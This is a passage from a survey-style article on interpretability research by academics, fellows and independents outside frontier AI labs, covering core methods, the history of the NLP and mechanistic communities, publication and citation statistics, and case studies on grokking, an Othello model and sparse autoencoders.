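# Volunteer, Student and Academic Interpretability Research Outside Frontier AI Labs

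## Interpretability research and the people who do it outside the labs

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by studying their internal workings. Engineers choose a modern model's design and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of unlabelled numbers inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the computations inside a network. The name also refers to the community that formed around this aim after 2020.

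Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they employ interpretability researchers. A good deal of this research also comes from outside the labs, from professors and their students, fellows on short programmes, staff of small non-profits, and hobbyists.

### Four methods and one sentence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. Its weights are parameters that are set in training and then stay fixed, while its activations are numbers it computes afresh for each input. Pythia-1b, a small model that the non-profit EleutherAI trained and released for research, has about a billion weights in 16 layers. For each word in a sentence, it holds a list of 2,048 activations that every layer updates. Each layer also has 8,192 units called neurons and eight attention heads, which carry information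 from one word's position to another's. Anyone who downloads the weights can print out all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they represent.

Researchers often begin with two inputs that differ in one way. "The key to the cabinet" should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the second sentence wrong, because "cabinet" is singular in both. To get both right, a model has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past "cabinet", and use it when it ranks the verbs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair, and the same example can illustrate all the main methods.

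Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. A researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations, labels each record by whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contained that information. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained such probes on activations from 1,000 sentences in an older type of language model that processes text one word at a time. Probes on the main activations of the model's upper layer recovered the subject's number about 90% of the time when the model went on to favour the correct verb, but less than two thirds of the time when it favoured the wrong one.

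A good probe score can mislead, however. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) cites an experiment in which probes also did well at identifying parts of speech from a network with random, untrained weights, so the probe itself may be doing the learning. Activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as three runs. For example, researchers first run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and store its activations. They then run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record how strongly it favours "is". In the third run, they use "The key to the cabinet" again but overwrite one component's activations with those stored from the first run. If "are" becomes more likely relative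 to "is", that component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Yao and colleagues turn this into a score. Let G be the logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by the probability of "are", so that G is positive when the model favours "is". Then:

sufficiency = (G(key) − G(patched)) / (G(key) − G(keys))

If G is +3 after "key" and −3 after "keys", and patching one component lowers the first value to 0, the component scores 3/6, or 50%, because patching it has half the effect of swapping the noun. A companion score, necessity, measures how much of the original preference disappears when the component's activations are replaced with their average over many sentences.

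By these measures, 18 of about 131,000 neurons and one attention head account for most of Pythia-1b's handling of agreement. Yao and colleagues also examined copies of the model saved during training. The model could do the task well after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but two attention heads carried the information early on and a different head carried it at the end. Accuracy changed little (99.0% early, 94.8% at the end), so testing the model's answers would not have revealed the switch.

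Steering changes a model's activations to change its behaviour. To make a steering vector for grammatical number, researchers average the activations over sentences with plural subjects, do the same for singular subjects, and subtract the singular average from the plural one. Adding this vector to the activations at "key" makes "are" more likely if the direction matters to the model. Giulianelli and colleagues tried an early relative of this method. Just after the subject, they nudged the activations towards values from which their probe would predict the correct grammatical number. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on difficult sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense built to the same patterns. This is much better evidence than a probe score that the model relied on what the probes had found. It is no use for improving a language model, because the nudge requires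 knowing the answer beforehand.

Single neurons are hard to study because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, a person can name each item. Instead of 2,048 unlabelled numbers at the word "keys", the researcher would see a short list of active items, one of which might mean "plural noun". In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built SAEs for the smallest Pythia model, with dictionaries 64 times as long as the lists they rewrote. They found items that detect the subject's number and others that promote the matching verb form. Fewer than 100 items explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

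That argument for SAEs looked strong in 2024 but looks weaker now. The rewriting lost 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and Marks and colleagues had to keep the lost part as a separate error term. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arora and others in which circuits made of ordinary neurons were as small as those made of SAE items, and their own result with 18 neurons supports that finding.

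### Who counts as an outside researcher

University researchers led all of these studies of agreement. Yao and colleagues work at the University of Texas at Austin and ETH Zurich. *Under the Hood* lists three University of Amsterdam students first, followed by two researchers from the same university. Professors who run interpretability groups, such as David Bau at Northeastern University and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel, co-write many papers, usually with doctoral students and sometimes with undergraduates.

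Fellows, a newer group, join a programme for some weeks or months and work under an experienced mentor. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which has run since 2021 and brings in many people with no background in machine learning.

Others work full time at small organisations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has a fairly representative mix of contributors, from EleutherAI, FAR AI, Decode Research and Apollo Research, from Harvard, MIT and King's College London, and from the labs Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Start-ups that study models without training frontier ones, such as Goodfire and Martian, also fall outside the labs.

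Some researchers work without an institution. *Sparse Feature Circuits* lists its second author, Can Rager, as "Independent". In 2020 a pseudonymous forum writer called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into next-word probabilities. In the cabinet sentence, it would show at which layer "are" becomes more probable than "is". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that researchers adopted the logit lens quickly.

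Many papers are hard to classify as inside or outside the labs. A typical example is a student's paper whose mentor and last author is a lab employee. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, mentors MATS fellows in this way. From here on, "outside research" means work led by people whom no frontier lab employs, even when a lab employee mentors or co-authors it. This definition includes the fellows' papers. It also includes *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), which university researchers led with one co-author from Google Research, and the survey by Barez and colleagues, though one of its many authors holds posts at both Anthropic and MIT.

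Under this rule, outsiders get credit for papers whose central idea may have come from a mentor who works at a lab. Counting any paper with a lab co-author as a lab paper would instead deny credit to the student who ran the experiments. People also change jobs, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a note from one author that the work predated a job at Anthropic.

### Two communities with one subject

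Researchers were trying to see what neural networks learn before any of these organisations existed. Barez and colleagues begin their history in the 1980s, with Geoffrey Hinton's work on how networks spread a concept over many units. The modern history is mostly about two groups that studied language models in parallel and, for some years, had little contact. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is the fullest account. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older, academic group and draw partly on colleagues' social media posts, so theirs is a participants' history, though they got comments on it from leading figures in the other group, including Nanda.

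The academic group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. From about 2016 its members published analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks, and in October 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Its organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, reported that it drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, and that *Under the Hood* won the best paper prize. Two years later the field's main conference series added a dedicated interpretability track.

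The other group started with computer vision. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues published a series of online articles called the Circuits thread. They analyzed an image-recognition network neuron by neuron and connection by connection, which was new in vision research. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this approach from saliency maps, the field's dominant technique, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the thread's focus shifted to language models, which the NLP group had been studying for five years.

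Many of the people who followed Olah's lead came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 these researchers shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this group existed.

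When the mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that this work rediscovered known methods. Belinkov wrote that one paper "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The history of activation patching supports their complaint. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer* (2022), a glossary that many beginners used, credited the technique to a 2022 paper, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two 2020 papers.

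The complaint also came from outside NLP. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made it on the AI Alignment Forum in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023). He had often heard senior people in the safety community advise juniors to read little and dive into projects, and he thought one result was a duplicated vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers had studied "entanglement", the mixing of several concepts in the same neurons, since at least 2012, and the safety community studied much the same problem under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition". In the comments, one reader added another example of neglected academic work, on causal abstraction. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for some of the cases, and a third said that reinventing and reframing ideas has value in itself.

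Mechanistic researchers answered that their work was different. Nanda avoided a strict technical definition in his guide and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and its taste in research problems. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, others argued that detailed accounts of mechanism gave a deeper understanding than the older NLP work had. This argument has some merit. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves grant that Anthropic's study of induction heads, pairs of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern, went beyond earlier work on individual heads and excited NLP researchers. But the complaint seems right about probing and patching. Appeals to culture do not help much, because they describe the researchers rather than the methods. Nanda's guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper he credited with the technique.

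Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. It can refer to research that establishes causes inside a model, to any research that looks inside a model, to whatever the mechanistic community produces, or to interpretability as a whole. The last meaning spread because NLP researchers adopted the label for practical reasons. The newer mechanistic community had brought in grant money, public attention and eager students.

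Since then the two groups have partly merged. The programme for the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, lists Saphra on a panel with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) includes mechanistic interpretability among its topics. In August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic brought academic and industry researchers together to discuss the next five years. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had helped to develop the work on causal abstraction that Casper's commenter thought neglected, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for that meeting. Methods have crossed over as well. "I have become a big convert to probes," Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on its podcast that summer.

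Students can now enter the field more easily than they could through invitation-only workshops. The regional New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI, 2026) had five student organisers from Boston University, and Saphra sat on its senior committee. Registration was open to anyone interested, whatever their experience.

The NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities have not fully merged. The NLP researchers scheduled their ninth workshop, BlackboxNLP (2026), for October in Budapest, while the mechanistic community held its third at ICML in the summer. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, reports that the second, in 2025, drew over 600 people. The meaning of "mechanistic" is also unsettled. The survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, reserves the word for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them, so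 a probe alone does not qualify. A recent LessWrong post, *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, reports a looser usage in which any study of a model's internals counts and the original project of reverse-engineering is called "ambitious" interpretability.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still closely tied to Anthropic and the AI safety movement, though increasingly practiced in academic labs. It also describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory of what networks compute, and a pragmatic camp, which wants interventions that work in particular cases. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop around that debate.

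## What counts of papers and authors show

The most direct way to measure how much interpretability research comes from outside the labs is to count papers and check who wrote them. The largest recent count, the AI Safety Research Tracker (2026), covers AI safety as a whole. It is a public database of the papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The tracker used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and divided those into 17 topics. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended, had 457, and adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to make them fail, had 298.

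Safety research has grown very fast at these conferences, from nine accepted papers in 2019 to 999 in 2026 at ICLR and ICML alone. Its share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, and interpretability became the largest topic in 2023. Some of this growth probably comes from researchers submitting work to conferences that they would once have posted on forums such as LessWrong. Mechanistic interpretability researchers posted most of their results on forums until mid-2023, and safety's share of accepted papers then rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024.

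The figure of 657 also leaves out some interpretability research, because another of the four classes covers truthfulness, reliability and "explainable AI", an older name for methods that explain a model's decisions. A paper on why a medical image classifier misreads certain scans may well have been classed there. The tracker's makers call this boundary fuzzy, and their language model worked only from titles and abstracts. It is safest to read 657 as the number of interpretability papers that looked relevant to AI safety.

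### One paper under two rules

To find out who did the work, the team searched the papers' full text for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Two ways of ranking the organisations gave very different results. By primary attribution, which credits each paper to the one organisation presumed to have led it, the fellowship programme MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian research institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. By any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

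For example, suppose a paper has four authors. The first is a doctoral student who did the work as a MATS fellow, the next two are another student and a professor at the same university, and the last is the fellow's mentor, who works at Google DeepMind. The first author lists only the university as an affiliation and thanks MATS in the acknowledgements.

By primary attribution, this is a MATS paper. The team counts a fellowship programme even when only the acknowledgements mention it, but counts a company only if the company's own people lead the paper. Google DeepMind therefore gets no credit under this rule, but it does when papers are counted by any affiliation. With fifty papers like this, the choice of rule would change Google DeepMind's total by 50.

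Primary attribution better fits the idea of outside research as work that outsiders lead, but it favours outsiders. The team acknowledges that its classifier was lenient with organisations other than companies. The classifier credited Mila with some papers that Mila members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The top three organisations have 48, 46 and 42 papers, which is too close for their order to mean much.

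The team could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had authors on at most 232 of them, or about 10%, and on fewer if some papers had authors from two of these labs. None of the three led more than 42 papers, so together they led at most 126, or between 5% and 6%. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of all affiliations, which would not change these shares much. By either count, people outside these three labs produced most of the safety research at the conferences, though some of them work for other companies, including ones that train large models.

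None of these figures or rankings separates interpretability from other safety topics. For example, interpretability made up 44% of MATS fellows' research in one round before summer 2024, and the programme planned to cut that to 35% in the next. But even if all 232 papers with an author from the three labs were about interpretability, which is very unlikely, 425 of the 657 interpretability papers (65%) would have no such author. The share would still be more than half after allowing for the missed affiliations and the few papers without full text.

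Most of these authors also have no visible tie to organisations that specialise in AI safety. About 600 of the 2,300 papers had a verified link to any organisation or funder on the team's list. That share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The specialised organisations publish more every year, but researchers with no link to them account for most of the growth. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts do not show how much money each funder gave.

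*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation, so a paper with an outside first author counts only if one of the companies posted it. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, second to research on improving human feedback, which had 31.

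Nineteen papers in 31 months is a small number for three well-funded companies, though it excludes results that the labs shared in other forms. Secrecy is probably not the main reason. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, whereas a paper on defences against attack might help attackers. They corrected an earlier version of their count because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

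### Universities and companies across AI

The balance between universities and companies is similar in AI research generally. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to sort AI preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) by the authors' institutions. Of 44,832 preprints from 2025, 18,335 came only from academic institutions, 2,594 only from companies and 7,441 from both. The model could not identify the affiliations for the other 16,462.

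There are enough unidentified papers to change the result, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of them from each year by hand. In the 2025 sample, 62% were academic and 30% were mixed. If the sample is representative, about 64% of all the 2025 preprints were purely academic, 28% were mixed and 9% came from companies alone.

The mixed group is hard to interpret because it would include both the invented paper and a paper by nine company employees and one student. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two other AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Academics and company researchers wrote 1,919 of them together, and most of these listed an academic first. If interpretability follows the same pattern, a rule that assigns every joint paper to the company will credit companies with a lot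 of work that academics led.

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether academics and company researchers write together as often as they would if teams formed at random. If every author is one or the other, and a proportion p of all authors are academics, the chance that a team of k people includes both is:

P(mixed) = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 80% of authors were academics and teams of four formed at random, 59% of papers would have both academic and non-academic authors. In every major subfield, the real share was well below the share expected from random mixing, and Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that collaboration is "suppressed". This seems too strong. People mostly write papers with colleagues from their own institution, so almost any two groups of institutions would fall short of random mixing, probably including European and American universities.

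### Whose papers others cite

Companies do much better on citations than on numbers of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It split the credit for each paper by author, so the invented paper would count as a quarter of a paper for Google DeepMind and three quarters for the university. On this basis, the universities produced 3,578 papers with an average of 22 citations, and the companies produced 1,527 with an average of 78. OpenAI's 64 papers had more citations than MIT's 607.

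Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind published more papers than the universities did. A few highly cited papers can dominate such totals. For example, the data omit an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. It had about 13,000 citations, which would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three quarters.

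Company-funded papers also have an advantage in median citations, which are less sensitive than averages to famous papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funders in their acknowledgements. The median was 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding, and 10 for papers with no recorded funder.

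This comparison groups papers by funder, not employer, so a university group with a Google grant counts as industry-funded even though its work is research outside the frontier labs. It is also unclear how much the money itself contributes to citations. Companies may choose to fund groups that are already well cited, and some highly cited industry papers introduce widely used tools, such as the programming library PyTorch.

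Two of the study's other statistics are weaker than they look. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers without funding. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. This favours small groups, because the h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest, with 4,801 papers. They also state that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation. The share of variation is the square of that, 1.8%, so funding type is little help in predicting how many citations a particular paper will get.

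None of these citation studies singles out interpretability, but *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) does so within NLP. It examines whether other researchers build on interpretability work or merely mention it. The study covers a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper from the two main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, the papers they cited, and the papers that cited them. Its "interpretability and analysis" category includes studies that test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. That category grew from 90 conference papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other topic in the comparison.

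Most citations to these interpretability papers came from work on other topics. Mosbach and colleagues labelled 556 of the citing papers by theme, based on their titles and abstracts. The largest group was 456 papers on other topics that the search engine Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. This is good evidence against the common complaint that interpretability leads to nothing practical, though it depends on an automatic label for "influence".

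At least one interpretability paper highly influenced 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues reasonably conclude that interpretability probably did not drive the most influential work in NLP, though 22 of 50 is a large share for a field with a reputation for being useless.

They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Among those who did not, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can do. Most respondents believed progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without it. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. The respondents had chosen to take part, about four in ten were doctoral students, and only five were full professors, so the survey may not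 represent the field well.

This picture dates from before much of the mechanistic community's work reached conferences. The network also groups papers by topic rather than by employer, so it cannot show how much of the influence came from universities.

### Work that the counts miss

A count of formal publications can miss almost the whole field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability". They got three results for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024.

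Forum posts are the largest gap in the counts of outside research. The pseudonymous post that introduced the logit lens would not appear in any of the conference counts. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog, along with the BlackboxNLP workshop and the general machine-learning conferences. Their survey partly made up for this, because respondents could name posts that had influenced them.

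Citation searches can also miss relevant work. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. The post's author, a former trader who was new to the field, started with about 350 papers and looked for others that cited at least three of them. When a commenter asked about missing sources, it turned out that the database had nothing from Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits thread.

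Reviewers who include blog posts still miss a lot of work. Arb Research's survey of safety research leaves out privately shared documents, Discord discussions, tweets and code repositories. Its reviewers try to include early and unclear ideas, but say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write up as a paper. These omissions probably affect hobbyists and beginners more than professors, who must publish papers to keep their jobs.

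Workshops accept some of the work that conferences leave out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the announcement of the field's first academic workshop, invited software, datasets and negative results as well as ordinary papers. But adding workshop papers to conference papers would count some work twice. The notice *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* welcomed papers that ICML had already accepted and papers under review at NeurIPS.

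Attendance gives a rough idea of interest. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that over 600 people attended the 2025 workshop. About as many signed up for the first BlackboxNLP workshop. The attendance figure does not separate students from lab employees, though, and many people who attend a workshop never publish on its subject.

Mentoring can also go unrecorded. The tracker's software looked at the affiliations on a paper's first page and at the beginning of the acknowledgements. If the authors thanked a fellowship programme deep in an appendix, the software could miss it and not count the paper towards that programme. It could also miss a lab employee who advised a student for months without becoming a co-author.

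Quality is even harder to measure. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, so every paper in the tracker has passed some review, but a minor variation on a known method counts as much as a discovery. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes most of the papers in its database as not substantive and attributes this to academic incentives to publish. This is one newcomer's impression, and the database is not limited to academics. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, but the database's creator advised readers not to put much weight on the scores. The tracker's makers considered scoring papers for their relevance to catastrophic risk but decided against it, because language models judged this badly and people sometimes disagreed.

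## Five discoveries made outside the labs

Unlike paper counts, case histories can show what outsiders found, how they found it, and how much of it later researchers kept. Five findings published between 2022 and 2025 are documented well enough for such histories.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text (a token is a word, part of a word or another symbol), while generating text takes about two per parameter for every token generated. A modern data-centre graphics card, or GPU, can do around 10¹⁴ operations a second.

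### Addition on a circle

Some networks memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for thousands of passes through the data, and then quite suddenly get the new ones right. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network while it groks. Neel Nanda, who did most of the research, and two of his co-authors were working independently, and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda had earlier spent time with Anthropic's interpretability team and wrote that the study would never have happened without its mentorship.

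The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons, which implies about 227,000 parameters. Its only task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes, and the researchers tested it on the rest. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or minutes on one GPU. The network soon scored 100% on its training pairs but needed about 10,000 passes to get close to 100% on the others.

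Modular addition works like a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network had learned to use a circle in the same way. It places each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It stores this angle as a cosine and a sine. The attention heads and neurons then combine the values for a and b:

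cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching identity gives sin(w(a+b)). Finally, the network scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if c is the right answer.

For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the answer modulo 113 is 17. With k = 14, 70 is at 242.1° and 60 is at 156.1°. These add up to 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°. Since 17 is also at 38.2°, it scores 1. The identity gives the same angle: (−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°.

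One value of k isn't enough, though, because 25 sits at 35.0° and scores 0.998, almost tying with the right answer. The network added up the scores from five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets only 1.4.

Tom Lieberum found the first clue when he noticed that values inside the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. Nanda then used Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves, to find the five frequencies that mattered. The best evidence that the network works this way comes from deleting parts of its output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger. Deleting everything else cut the error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

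Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could track it through training. The network memorised for about the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the circular algorithm until about pass 9,400, although its error on new pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came only after that, while weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, was removing the memorised answers.

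Later studies explored how far the algorithm extends. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the analysis to a wider class of operations that mathematicians call groups, and used it to study whether different networks learn the same solutions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports similar algorithms in networks whose weights are limited to two or three values, though noise made them harder to read. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) shows grokking in sums of up to five numbers, but describes the theory as incomplete.

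The analysis does not carry over easily to other arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some modular operations have no neat algorithm to look for, and it needs different measures of progress for addition and multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and could not predict when a network would grok.

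### A board inside a move predictor

A model that predicts legal moves in a board game might rely only on which moves tend to follow which, or it might keep track of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

They chose Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own. They trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as A4. The model got no information about the board or the rules. It had about 25 million parameters, and a game has up to 60 moves, so one pass through the data takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is about 300 times the compute used for the addition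 network, but it still takes only hours on one GPU.

The trained model's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another model without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong.

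To check whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. The model's predicted moves then matched the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. This is good evidence that the model used its internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

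Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that second conclusion less than a year later in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used linear probes on the same model, which Li and colleagues had released, to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. These probes got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

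The new question works better because the colours swap roles every turn. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" one move later. A linear probe for colour needs a direction in the activations that always means "black", but the direction the model uses means "black" on half of the turns and "white" on the rest. The probe's 75% accuracy is about what it would get by telling empty squares from occupied ones and guessing the colours. Over a whole game, about 47% of squares are empty, and guessing would get half of the other 53% right, for a total of 73.5%.

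The "mine" and "yours" directions also made editing easier. Li and colleagues had needed several rounds of optimisation to flip a disc. Adding a steering vector at each layer worked equally well, with 0.10 errors per position. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg concluded that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model, since black and white seem the obvious categories to a person looking at the board. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, so the correction came partly from the original team.

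The model's internal board does not explain everything it does. From about move 30, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board can be read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspect that it has shortcuts for the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed its late moves, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-examines the question with new probing methods and several language models.

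### A dictionary for activations

The Othello probes worked only after someone guessed the right categories. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid such guesses by learning a dictionary of categories from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could work on a language model. Between them, its five authors listed EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research as affiliations.

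The problem they worked on came from Anthropic, whose researchers had proposed in 2022 that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons. Lee Sharkey, who became one of the five authors, and two others proposed the remedy in a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

Cunningham and colleagues used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They ran them on web text and stored the activations of one layer. Each record is a list of numbers x, 512 long in the smaller model. The autoencoder turns x into a list c, which gives an amount for every item in its dictionary, and then rebuilds x from those amounts:

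c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a dictionary item, and b is a list of learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each item is either absent or present in some positive amount. Training adjusts M and b to make the following as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

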